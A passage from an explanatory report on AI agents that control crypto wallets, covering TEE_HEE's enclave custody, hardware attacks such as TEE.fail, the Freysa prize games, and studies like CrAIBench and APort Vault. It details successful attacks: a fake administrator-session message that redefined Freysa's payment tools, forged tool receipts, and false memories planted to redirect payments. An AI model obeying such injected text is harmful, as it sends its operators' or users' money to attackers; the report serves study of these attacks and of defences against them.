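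The tools were also new. Phala's *Dstack Completes Security Audit* (2025) describes the framework's first security audit, about seven months after TEE_HEE's launch. Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity spent just under three weeks reviewing parts of the code. In a later security update, Phala told users to upgrade the program it had used to decode TEE_HEE's certificate. The improvements included a check on the identity of the component that signs such certificates. Someone who followed the walkthrough in 2024 may therefore have run a weaker test than they thought.

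### What people kept

Even if every check succeeds, the certificate covers only some of the six powers. The most important change came a week after launch. The table is based on the assumption that the hardware was sound and the hidden part of the configuration file was harmless.

| Power | First seven days | After 5 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The program in the enclave | The program, and also the administrator if the timer released the Ethereum key |
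| Decide | A model outside the enclave, which OpenRouter connects to the program | The same |
| Post | The program | The program and anyone who can read its debug log |
| Change | Nobody, while the virtual machine keeps running | The administrator can hand the X account to different software |
| Supply | OpenRouter, the holders of the API keys and the owner of the machine | The same |
| Stop | Anyone who can unplug the machine | The same |

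The team kept the agent's accounts, its database of memories and the loop that drives it inside the enclave. OpenRouter, which relayed the agent's requests to the language model, was outside it, so someone at OpenRouter could have substituted a different answer without invalidating the certificate.

The API keys gave people another way to interfere with the agent. Whoever put the keys in the configuration file knew them, and the holder of a paid account can normally cancel its keys at any time. The Nous Research README also lists an X developer account as a requirement for running such an agent. The owner of that account could presumably have disabled the app that X had issued the token for. Either action could have silenced the agent without moving any money.

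Nous Research compared the agent's model, memory and software to its body, and its accounts to its property, which it defined as what one can independently defend. By that definition, TEE_HEE had a weak claim to its accounts. It could keep a password from its developers, but it could not stop someone from shutting it down, and it was due to hand over the password later.

### The seven-day release

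The program launched on 29 October 2024 with a seven-day timer. When the timer ran out on 5 November, the program was set to print the account's credentials to its debug log, where the human administrator could read them and take the account back.

A transfer that reverses itself after a week fails the third requirement, that it be technically irreversible. The Nous Research README contains both the requirement and the seven-day recovery period, and classes the recovery period as a security feature, not a limitation. The announcement has a similar conflict, since it says the X password never leaves the enclave but later describes when the program will print it.

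The team did disclose the timed release at launch, explaining that it would let an administrator recover the account or move it to a new AI owner. With only one machine, a hardware failure could otherwise have locked everyone out for good. The claim "no human can use this account before 5 November" is more modest than the team's language about freedom, but much easier to defend. During that week the developers could stop the agent, but according to the announcement they could not take over its account early.

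The certificate does not show when the week is over, because the program obtained it right after changing the password and its contents stay the same. Repeating Phala's calculation on 6 November, or today, would give the same match as on 30 October. Readers would have to know about the timer and count the days to realize that the certificate no longer supported the claim of exclusive control. If the administrator then used the password while leaving the agent running, followers would again face the mechanical turk problem, because they could not tell the administrator from the agent.

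### Did the timer release the Ethereum key?

The published descriptions do not settle whether the program will also print the Ethereum key, which matters more than the X password for a claim about money. The announcement says that the program will print "the account credentials". That most naturally means the passwords for X and the email account, since the announcement discusses the Ethereum key separately and says that only the agent has access to it. But to explain how the key stays secret, the team promises only not to release it to any external API call, which does not rule out printing it to a log on the same machine.

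The README lists "recovery period for admin access" without naming the secrets involved, and Phala's walkthrough doesn't discuss the timer. The code that runs when the timer expires would show which secrets it prints. Until someone cites that code, the claim that "no human ever had the Ethereum key" is unconfirmed for any date after 5 November.

It is also unclear whether the agent could spend its ether, the currency of Ethereum. Nous Research says the agent could send and receive ether. An address can receive money whether or not any software is running. To send it, the model would have needed a payment tool to call, and the announcement doesn't describe one, only a program that holds a key and posts every 30 minutes. The tool may have existed and the team may have thought it too simple to explain, or "ability to send" may have meant only that the program had the key it would need.

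Deep Tide TechFlow repeats an X user's finding about the first address to send money to the wallet, but doesn't mention any payment from the wallet. The blockchain record would show whether there was one. A payment during the first week would be good evidence that the program could sign, but not that the model chose the recipient. If the timer printed the key, a person might have made any payment after that week.

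A working payment tool would also have made OpenRouter a bigger risk. While the agent could only post, a false answer from the model service would have caused embarrassment at worst. With a payment tool, such an answer could have emptied the wallet, unless the program limited the model's spending.

There is no known public record of what happened to the credentials after the seventh day. An index of the code repository shows a change on 7 November, two days after the timer expired, but not what the change was. *TEE.CEO*, a write-up of an AI character built at the ETHGlobal Bangkok programming competition in mid-November 2024, says that half of the character runs in Intel TDX "alongside tee_hee_he". This suggests that the agent was still running after the deadline, but not whether the administrator had taken the account back, moved it to a new AI or left the passwords in the log.

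### An operator who can open the machine

Two versions of the announcement differ on how secure the enclave is. The version on Nous Research's website says the technology makes it "difficult" for developers to access or modify the AI after deployment, while the other says "physically impossible". It is unclear which wording came first. Phala took the stronger position in 2024, writing that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent.

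Later research supports the word "difficult". In autumn 2025, two groups published physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) names three generations of its Xeon server processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack affects every processor with TDX that Intel has shipped since the earliest of those generations. TEE_HEE's machine was almost certainly of an affected type.

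The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and watches the traffic to the processor. That traffic is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same scrambled output. The attacker can look for repetitions and work out secrets from them. An older Intel design for consumer PCs resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the internal workings of enclaves changed significantly when they moved from PCs to server processors.

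*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attacker must also compromise the core of the machine's operating system. That is a serious obstacle for an intruder, but an operator who owns the server already controls its operating system and can open the case at any time.

Such an operator could undermine a claim like TEE_HEE's in two ways. They could recover a private key from the enclave's memory, which would give them custody again, or they could forge the certificate. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that attackers can also extract attestation keys, which enclaves use to prove they are genuine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX certificate with nonsensical measurements, and that it still passed at Intel's highest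 trust level.

Forgery is the worse problem for outsiders. A forger could fill in the measurements of an honest program. The chain of hashes would match and the signatures would lead back to Intel, even though the agent ran on an ordinary computer and the operator had held its key from the first day. Phala's walkthrough assumed that nobody can produce a fake certificate unless the enclave technology is broken.

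Intel replied that its product still does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this type. Many enclave developers responded similarly. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, another post on Flashbots' forum, puts "attacks" in quotation marks for this reason and says that most people who use enclaves rely on cloud servers to keep strangers away from the hardware. Secret Labs, which also runs enclave services, called the attack effectively impossible in a data centre. Flashbots wrote that the attacks compromised none of its production systems.

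Phala (2025) likewise said that its customers were safe because its servers were in guarded data centres. It no longer claimed that enclaves could withstand physical access, and now wrote that attestation proves what is running but not where it runs or who can physically reach the machine. After WireTap, Phala had said that dstack was unaffected because it did not use SGX, an older Intel enclave technology. But TEE.fail worked against TDX, which dstack does use.

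Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. That standard is too strict for many customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly wants protection from hackers and other tenants, and can reasonably rely on the data center's physical security for the rest. But the claim that no human can sign for an agent has to exclude the person who owns the machine. The developers' reply works fairly well if the operator rents from a large cloud provider and cannot enter the building, but hardly at all if the operator owns the server or is a friend of the people who do.

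Developers have therefore begun to add evidence of where the machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol in which both the chip maker and the data centre's operator vouch for the machine, and mentions a comparable scheme from Intel. Phala wants to publish a list of approved processors and data centres, so that anyone can check whether a program is running on one of them. An agent's followers would then have to trust the data centre's staff, who are less likely than the agent's creator to be interested in its wallet.

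A server's location does not protect it from attacks that need no physical tampering. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from a line of AMD server processors with software alone. TEE_HEE used Intel hardware, which has had similar problems. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* examined an October 2025 attack that can potentially recover some data from TDX if the attacker has full control of the host machine. Flashbots concluded that its products were not directly affected, because it trusted its cloud providers not to misuse that control.

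Better chips could eventually help. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* argues that the technology to stop these physical attacks has long existed, and that manufacturers left it out because most buyers would not accept slower machines. *TEE Anchor* agrees that the remedy lies in the processor's encryption engine, but considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust fix.

There is no sign that anyone attacked TEE_HEE in this way, and it is unclear who could have. Nous Research wrote that "we" could pull the plug, so the team either had access to the machine or could ask someone who did. Phala mentions a system image "dumped from our server", which suggests that Phala hosted the machine. TEE.fail became public one day short of a year after the launch, long after the X password was due for release. But if the timer never printed the Ethereum key, and the virtual machine is still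 running with no way to make payments, a physical attack might be the only way left to spend the ether.

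## Freysa: how players persuaded an AI to release its prize

An enclave can keep an agent's key from the people who run the machine, but it can't stop strangers from persuading the agent's language model to pay them. Freysa's anonymous developers built a series of paid games around this risk. Players beat Freysa in each of the first three, called Acts, and won about $81,000.

### The rules of Act I

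In Act I, the model could call two tools. Calling approveTransfer would send the entire prize pool to the author of the latest message and end the game, while calling rejectTransfer turned the player down. Willison notes that the source code and system prompt were public, so players knew what instructions the model had been given.

The prompt gave Freysa a playful character modelled on the AI companions in the films *Her* and *Blade Runner 2049*. Its only defence was written instructions, which warned the model that users would try to get money out of it and forbade it to approve a transfer under any circumstances. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes another line, saying that Freysa would fail if it decided to send the money "regardless of anything that is said".

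Players paid for each message in ether on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. According to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the project's code repository, the prize pool started at $3,000 and grew by 70% of every fee. The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to a cap of $4,500. The Decoder reported that the other 30% went to the developer. In The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the developers later relayed a different answer in Freysa's name, saying that half of that 30% would go back to players and half would pay for future Acts.

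Under the rules, a timer would start after 1,500 failed attempts, and the game would end if an hour passed without a new message. Alea Research, which analyses crypto projects, wrote that the last player would then get 20% of the pool and all the players would share the remaining 90% according to how many messages they had sent. Those shares add up to 110%, so the last player's was probably 10%.

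The game never came close to this ending. Rising 0.78% per message, the fee would have reached its $4,500 cap at message 788. Players would have had to spend about $3.8 million in total to reach the 1,500th message and start the timer.

### What the messages cost

Each fee was 1.0078 times the previous one, so the price of message n was:

fee(n) = $10 × 1.0078^(n−1)

The winning message was the 482nd. By the formula it cost $10 × 1.0078^481, or about $420. The fees form a geometric series, which gives the total for all 482 messages:

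total = $10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

The pool's 70% share of that is about $37,100, and the starting $3,000 brings it to about $40,100. The press reported larger amounts.

| Amount | By the formula | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the last message | $420 | $444.36 (Willison); $449.22 (The Block) |
| Prize | $40,100 | $47,316.05 (The Block); 13.19 ether, about $47,000 (The Decoder) |

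Ether's price probably explains part of the difference. If the developers set the first fee as an amount of ether and raised that amount by 0.78% each time, each fee's dollar value would have changed with ether's price. A 7% rise in ether during the week of the game would have raised the last fee from $420 to $449.

The same rise would lift the pool only to about $42,900, leaving roughly $4,400 of the prize unexplained. Ether would have had to rise by 18% to account for the full prize, and the last fee would then have been about $496, well above either reported figure. The pool may have started with more than $3,000, or somebody may have added money to it. The record of payments into the game's contract on Base would show whether either happened.

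The Decoder gives $418.93 as the average price of a message. That can't be right, because $53,000 spread over 482 messages is about $110 each. The $418.93 figure is within a dollar or so of the formula's price for the last message, so it is probably that fee, mislabeled.

### Why message 482 worked

Act I drew 195 players, and their first 481 messages failed. The Block reports that some players posed as security auditors and one told Freysa that approving the transfer would "transcend mere compliance" and build trust between humans and AI. In *Strange AI flirting contest with thousands of dollars in prizes*, Anh Vũ writes that pleading, threats and invented stories also failed in the first two Acts. One player appealed to an ancient manuscript of forgotten wisdom.

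Willison extracted a log from the game's website that appears to be the winning conversation, including the seven messages before the last one. One player argued that the prompt banned approving a transfer but not *deciding* to approve it. Another suggested a symbolic approval that would leave the treasury untouched. A third wrote in French and invited Freysa to improvise. Freysa refused each of them with a string of dance metaphors.

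Most of these players accepted that the tool paid out money and looked for a reason why Freysa should break the rule and use it. The prompt was written to guard against such arguments, since the rule applied no matter what anyone said.

The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, left Freysa's rule intact but misdescribed the tools it applied to. The winning message imitated the text of a computer terminal, with a notice that the old session was over and an administrator's session had begun. In it, the player instructed the model to output only a tool call, which ruled out a refusal or an explanation. The player repeated that Freysa must protect the treasury, but described approveTransfer as the tool for accepting money and rejectTransfer as the tool for blocking withdrawals. Finally, the player offered to contribute $100. The model called approveTransfer, and p0pular.eth received the whole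 pool.

The model had obeyed its instructions under the player's definitions of the tools. The system prompt in the log forbids approving a transfer but never names the tools, so the player's false description did not contradict it. Software normally gives a model a separate description of each tool, and Freysa's descriptions may have been too brief to outweigh the player's version.

Imitating a terminal probably helped because the system prompt and the players' messages reached the model in the same transcript. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above anything a user writes, but no separate mechanism enforces that ranking. A user's message written in the style of the system can sometimes get the same priority as the system prompt.

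It is hard to say which part of the message mattered most. p0pular.eth may also have been lucky, because the same model can answer the same text differently on a second try. The cleverest part was that the player kept the most important instruction and used it. Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress, interviewed for PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, missed this when he summed up the strategy as asking the model to ignore all previous instructions.

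A few lines of ordinary code could have detected the trick. The player had offered to deposit $100 but had not sent it, and the tool call would send out about $47,000. But in Act I, the model's call was enough to trigger the payout.

### Acts II and III

The developers ran two more Acts over the following weeks. The figures for them come from The Block.

| | Act I | Act II | Act III |
|---|---|---|---|
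| Goal | Get Freysa to send the prize | The same | Get Freysa to say "I love you" |
| Highest possible fee | $4,500 | $20 | $200 |
| Share of fees added to the prize | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Prize | $47,316.05 | $12,920.08 | $20,843.04 |

Act II had a lower cap in response to players who had found Act I too expensive. The change also made repeated attempts much cheaper. Each message added at most $14 to the pool, so if fees alone filled it, players must have sent at least 923 messages, almost twice as many as in Act I.

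The Block says only that the Act II winner succeeded in a similar way to p0pular.eth. Anh Vũ, drawing on a TechCrunch report, writes that the winners of both Acts used code to convince Freysa that it would lose all the money unless it made the transfer. But the message in Act I threatened no loss, so someone may have applied a description of Act II to both.

For Act III the developers changed the defence as well as the goal. They hid the system prompt at first and revealed it bit by bit over seven days. According to Anh Vũ, they also added a "guardian angel", a second AI that screened messages for manipulation. Alea Research says it also compared Freysa's replies with earlier ones and checked that Freysa's actions fitted its instructions. A player now had to get past both models in a conversation of five messages.

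A player still won, which Alea Research credits to patience and gradually building shared understanding rather than demanding that Freysa say "I love you". The win is little evidence of how good the guardian was, because winning no longer meant breaking a rule. Freysa was allowed to say the words to a player who deserved them, so the guardian could have screened for manipulation perfectly and still let the winner through. A fair test would have kept the goal of Act I and added only the guardian.

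In a later game, Meme Engine, players competed for $15,632 by submitting memes that also had to avoid being flagged as hidden attempts at manipulation. Alea Research reports that the winner submitted a nonsense phrase in the form of a system command, which triggered Freysa's testing software. If the guardian was active, it failed to catch a trick much like the one that had won Act I.

The Block quoted Freysa, in the interview relayed by its developers, as saying that its systems naturally become more resistant to manipulation as it evolves. The games can't confirm this because the goals, prices and defences changed from one to the next.

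### What one success in 482 attempts can show

Act I proved that a stranger could direct the funds by talking to the agent. A single success disproved the prompt's claim that this could never happen. The success rate of 1 in 482 messages, or 0.2%, is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a message will fool an agent like Freysa, because players could build on each other's failures and their messages varied enormously in quality.

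The conditions were also unusual. Geftic pointed out to PYMNTS that this was a game in which people paid to trick the AI, not a weakness someone had found in a financial application. Many agents with a few hundred dollars will never attract 195 people competing to empty them. The defence was also poor by design, since a developer who seriously wanted to protect $47,000 would not have given a model a tool that sends everything to whoever is talking to it.

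In other respects, attackers faced harder conditions in the game than they would outside it. By the end, a player was staking more than $400 on a prize of about $47,000, so a message was worth sending only if it had at least a roughly 0.9% chance of winning. Replying to an agent that reads replies on X is free, and an attacker can try thousands of variations. Freysa's players also could not easily test their messages beforehand. They had the prompt and the code, but SourcePulse notes that the repository did not specify the exact model.

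Freysa also used a model from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have run larger tests on newer models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their operators' rules. The competition used 22 models and 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody lost real money. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The success rate against Freysa was 0.2%, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

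p0pular.eth's approach turned up again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists fake announcements of a new session among the common strategies, alongside imitation system prompts and forged passages of the model's own reasoning. Its examples all worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the competition. The organizers found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5, for instance, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to fool.

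The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. Depending on the model, a single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, and most models broke nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had all worked on some model before, so the figures reflect what an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks could do, rather than a member of the public trying a first idea.

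### Instructions in what the agent reads and remembers

Freysa's players had to type their messages into a chat, where the model could treat them as suspect. An agent that browses the web or reads social media also takes in text from outside the chat, and an attacker can plant instructions there. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the 2025 competition, it succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the chat. For prohibited actions, the category closest to an unauthorized payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The scenarios for the two kinds of attack differed, which may account for some of the gap.

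Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents with cryptocurrency in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They used ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework that keeps private keys away from the language model and whose agents collectively managed more than $25 million. They gave an agent a wallet, connected it to an X account and replied to it there with a polite request to transfer 0.001 ether to their "other account". The agent paid. That transfer was on a test network with worthless coins, so they repeated the request on the real Ethereum network, and the agent paid again.

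Patlan and colleagues stopped this attack by wrapping everything from X in tags and telling the model to treat the contents as data, not instructions, but they then found a way around this defence.

An ElizaOS agent stores its conversations in one database and draws on them later, whichever platform they came from. The researchers sent an agent a message on the chat service Discord containing made-up conversation history, followed by an innocent question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Later, a user on X asked it to send some ether to someone. The agent found the false history in its memory and sent the ether to the researchers' address instead.

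This is more troubling than what happened to Freysa, because the person whose request triggers the payment has done nothing wrong and may be the agent's owner. The attacker may have left long before the payment, and reading the latest conversation wouldn't reveal the cause.

To measure the problem, the team built a benchmark called CrAIBench, with more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attacks. They tested four models, each with several system prompts, including one that told the model to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction. Instructions hidden in outside data hardly ever worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four, but false memories worked on it 55.1% of the time.

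The benchmark places the false memory directly in the text the model receives, so the 55.1% applies only when the attacker has already planted it. The Discord experiment shows that this is possible in ElizaOS, but the chance of completing both steps against a well-defended agent would be lower. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Training worked better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues further trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories attached and 3,000 ordinary ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at normal tasks. But the test had only 31 simple tasks and 121 attacks, and the attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data, while a determined attacker would look for another kind.

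### Rules that the model cannot change

All of these defences depend on the model judging correctly. An operator can instead put an ordinary program between the model and the money to block any payment that breaks a fixed rule. Persuasive messages don't affect this program, because it checks only payment details such as the amount and recipient.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested the difference this makes. Between March and August 2026, Uchibeke's company invited the public to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments, with a $6,500 prize pool. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 usable attacks, drawn from 1,128 sessions, against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one condition the bank made every payment the model requested, while in the other a program first checked each request against a written policy.

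The game had five levels. On levels 2 to 4, the policy allowed payments to one or three named recipients, within limits.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Replays with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check let thousands of payments through to approved recipients, so it did not reach zero by blocking everything. It refused 187 requests, 148 of them because of the recipient. The models asked for payments about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from the check rather than from more cautious models.

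The 140 failures were less than 0.2% of replays, which suggests that recent models are hard to fool in this way. They came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. Most of the failures in replays of complete conversations at level 2 involved a forged receipt, text made to look as if the agent's own verification tool had already approved the recipient. The forgery fooled seven of the 14 models. Like p0pular.eth, these attackers gave the model false information about its tools.

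Five models made no forbidden payments, but Uchibeke advises operators against relying on the choice of one of them alone, arguing that the attackers' effort was limited and that success on these levels didn't track how the models behaved on level 1, where any recipient was allowed. The test also replayed messages that people wrote for the live game, and a replay can't adapt when a different model refuses. An attacker who can see the refusal and try again has a better chance.

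The top prize, $5,000 for level 5, went unclaimed after 879 attempts, unlike the prize in Freysa's Act I. This result is much weaker evidence than those from levels 2 to 4, because the level 5 policy allowed no payments, so the only way to win was to break the checking program itself. The system prompt even instructed the model to call the payment tool and stated that a guard would intercept the call. The models made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 replays without the check and in none with it, as the rule guaranteed.

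Even a perfect recipient check can't stop unjustified payments to approved recipients. On level 4, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of replays without the check, almost always to the one approved recipient. The outside program would have allowed most of these requests, and nobody determined whether the payments had a genuine purpose. An attacker who is on the approved list, or who only wants to waste the agent's money, can still succeed by persuading the agent. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the checking system, but others can recalculate the main results from the published data.

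### When a payment looks safe and isn't

A list of approved recipients suits an agent that pays the same few suppliers. It is less useful for one that trades, because a trade sent to an approved contract can still lose most of its value. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes checking the consequences of a transaction instead.

The checking program holds the private key, so the agent can't sign by itself. When the agent proposes a transaction, the program runs it on a copy of the blockchain, records how the wallet would change, and checks the result against a policy. In Ghosh's experiments, a trade could lose at most $25 plus 3% of the value leaving the wallet, or $325 on a $10,000 trade. Total losses in one session could not exceed $5,000.

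A trial run shows only what would happen at that moment, and an attacker may change the conditions before the real transaction goes through. In one of Ghosh's scenarios, the attacker controls a token that charges a fee on every transfer. The fee is zero during the trial run, but the attacker then raises it to between 30% and 90%, so most of a payment may never reach the recipient. The program therefore attaches minimum results to the transaction, such as the amount a recipient must receive, and the wallet, which is a smart contract, cancels the transaction if the results fall short.

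Ghosh wrote 260 scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless, and scored each defence on both.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Trial run and policy only | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Trial run, policy and attached minimum results | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The full system missed nine attacks, all with the same design. The agent made 20 to 30 trades through the attacker's exchange and lost about 1.8% on each, which was within the 3% limit. Only the session budget stopped the losses, at a little under $4,800, and the budget starts over if the attacker can return for another session.

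Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, so the 93.6% figure does not predict how well the system would protect real wallets. The results for each type of attack are more informative, as is a comparison with an AI reviewer that had roughly the same job as Freysa's guardian angel. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 approve or reject the transactions in 120 of the scenarios. Claude stopped 58.3% of the attacks, while the full system stopped 93.3% on the same subset.

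Extra information did not raise that rate. When the reviewer could also see the trial run, it caught more fake exchanges, but it approved all five attacks in which the attacker rewrote a contract after the check, up from two without the trial run. The reviewer's one advantage over the fixed rules was that it recognized trades that were dangerously open to manipulation before anything had gone wrong.

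Ghosh also let two Claude models operate the wallet and planted instructions in what they read. Both ignored a fake invoice and a promoted fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money between blockchains, because the documentation they had read recommended it. The checking program refused the deposit. Ghosh did only 20 of these runs, and the models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual.

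Freysa's developers could not have protected Act I with rules like these, because sending the whole pool to a stranger was a legitimate way for the game to end. Most agents have narrower jobs. Dana's hypothetical tipping agent has to pay programmers it has never dealt with, so a list of approved recipients wouldn't work, but its signing program could reject any tip above $20 and stop after $100 a day. A programmer who talked the model into a $1,000 tip would get nothing, though one who settled for $20 at a time could collect $100 on the first day. Dana would have until the next morning to notice before the agent could pay out more.

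## Freysa: who held the funds and who could change the agent

p0pular.eth had to persuade a model to release the Act I prize. The developers may not have needed to persuade it, depending on what their software and the contract with the money in it let them do. The project later turned to a more ambitious design, in which the agent holds its own keys and a committee approves changes to its code.

### Who could pay out the Act I prize

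Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's code repository, describes a payout with no human involved: once the model approved, a contract on Base sent the pool to the player. But the system prompt it quotes instructed the model to assume that a "financial team" would act on its decision, and if that team existed, people made the payment.

The line is poor evidence of a real team. Developers often describe an imaginary setting in a prompt, and this one gave the model a reason to think its answer had consequences. The line may also come from a version of the prompt that the players never faced. The prompt in Starlog has the model set a decision to "True", but in Act I the model called approveTransfer. The Block also quoted the same rule without mentioning "True".

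Starlog is not strong evidence for an automatic payout either. It criticizes the project's documentation for leaving out the complete contract code and concludes only that the contract "appears to trust" the model's decision.

A program outside the blockchain had to turn the model's tool call into a signed transaction. Anyone who could use that program's private key could presumably have sent the same transaction without the model. Neither Starlog nor The Block's report on Act I mentions an enclave, and on an ordinary server the developers could have read the key. If the contract would pay only someone who had bought a message, a dishonest developer could have bought one under another name, and the theft would have looked like a win on the blockchain.

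The developers might also have been able to withdraw the pool openly. They received the 30% of fees that stayed out of the pool. Either the payment system split each fee as it arrived, or the developers withdrew their share later. If they withdrew it from the same contract, they could have taken the pool too, unless the code limited them to their share.

The code of the contract that held the prize would show which address could trigger a payout, and whether any address could empty the pool or replace the code. Etherscan, a site for inspecting blockchain records, displays the code of a different contract, FreysaNFT, which issues digital collectibles. That code has fields for the addresses of an owner and an airdrop manager, who hands out free tokens. Such roles are common and often harmless, but they would matter in the prize contract. Checking for them requires the code of the contract that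 received the players' fees, because the version in a repository may differ from the one in use.

An emergency exit would have had a legitimate purpose. The game's timer started only after 1,500 failed attempts. If the model's provider had banned the developers' account before then, nobody could have won or started the timer, and without an exit the pool would have been stuck. But the exit would also have given custody of the pool to whoever held its key.

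The developers paid the winners. In *Freysa*, the pseudonymous writer onchainlu put the prizes from the first five games at more than $103,000. The payments are good evidence that the developers were honest, but they may still have had the power to take the money.

The Block reported the prizes in Acts II and III but didn't explain who could sign the transactions to pay them out. *Freysa AI Explained*, a guide from the crypto payments company Plisio, describes a stronger safeguard, in which a contract pays only after checking a zkTLS proof, which ties a message to an encrypted connection with a particular web service. Developers could not satisfy such a contract with a private key alone. But the guide is weak evidence about custody in the early games, because it was written in 2026, doesn't distinguish between the Acts on this point, and dates the Act I win to 30 November 2024, a day after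 The Block had reported it.

### Fresh keys for each epoch

According to onchainlu, by about February 2025 Freysa's signing program ran in a Nitro Enclave on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The enclave generated the private key and signed with it, so that even the agent's creators could not use the key. Amazon provides the isolation, runs the data centre and vouches for the attestation. A customer therefore can't carry out a physical attack like TEE.fail, but everyone has to trust Amazon.

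The enclave signed transactions, and software outside it handled the network connections and broadcast them. Someone who controlled that software could hold back a signed transaction but could not alter it without invalidating the signature.

The design divides the agent's life into epochs, during which its code stays the same. An epoch ends in three steps.

1. The enclave signals that the epoch is ending, and committee members propose updates in a public code repository.
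2. The committee decides on each change by m-of-n approval.
3. A new enclave starts with the updated code. The old one checks its attestation, and the new one generates its own keys and takes over the agent's memory.

To protect the memory on the way, the old enclave arranges its records in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. With four records whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings:

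root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

Altering any record changes the root. The new enclave checks that the records match the root, and it also checks the hardware manufacturer's signatures and the evidence that the previous enclave ran authorized code. If any check fails, the handover stops.

These checks show that nobody changed the memories in transit, but they don't show that the memories are true. If an attacker planted a false conversation, as Patlan and colleagues did with an ElizaOS agent, it would pass every later handover with a valid proof.

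Fresh keys also leave the new enclave with a new, empty address, a problem onchainlu doesn't discuss. The old enclave could send the funds to that address before shutting down, but a crash before the transfer would strand them. Alternatively, a smart contract could hold the funds and replace the old key with the new one on its list of approved signers. Custody would then depend on who can edit the list, since a committee with that power could add its own key.

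### What the template leaves to the deployer

Freysa's developers also published an enclave template for people who want to run their own agents. Its set-up guide, *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent*, gives the deployer a lot of control. The deployer packages the agent's code, rents the AWS server, copies a list of variables into a configuration file, builds the enclave's image and starts the enclave. The deployer can also shut it down with one command, "make stop".

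Developers typically use such variables for API keys to paid services, and sometimes for the model's name or the web address where the agent reaches it. If the address is set this way, a deployer could point the agent to a server that returns whatever answers the deployer chooses. The enclave would sign the resulting payments without anyone having stolen the key. The deployer still could not read a key that the enclave had generated, or exceed a spending limit written into the code.

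Whether outsiders could notice such a change depends on whether the configuration file is part of the image. In the guide, deployers fill in the file before they build the image, which suggests that it is. A new variable would then produce a new hash, but nobody could reproduce that hash without the secret values, much as with TEE_HEE's configuration file. If the file instead reaches the enclave separately, outsiders could rebuild the image, but its hash would not depend on the variables.

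The private key could also be one of the variables. Freysa's published agent framework includes sample transfers signed with a private key and others made through Safe, a shared wallet that can require several approvals. For the Safe transfers, a mock signing program reads its private key from a variable called PRIVATE_KEY. That is normal for a test, but a developer who set up a real agent this way would know the key before the enclave started.

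The template also handles handovers differently from the design that onchainlu describes. In an optional procedure called key-sync, the new enclave receives the existing agent's secrets, so the money does not have to move. A second enclave with the same key can also serve as a backup. This is useful because a Nitro Enclave has no permanent storage, and running "make stop" on the only enclave that holds a key would destroy the key. But one faulty update could expose the key permanently. If each epoch has a new key, a thief cannot use an old one once the money has moved.

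To use key-sync, the deployer enters the address of the committee's Safe wallet and the number of approvals required. The sample settings are for Sepolia, a test network.

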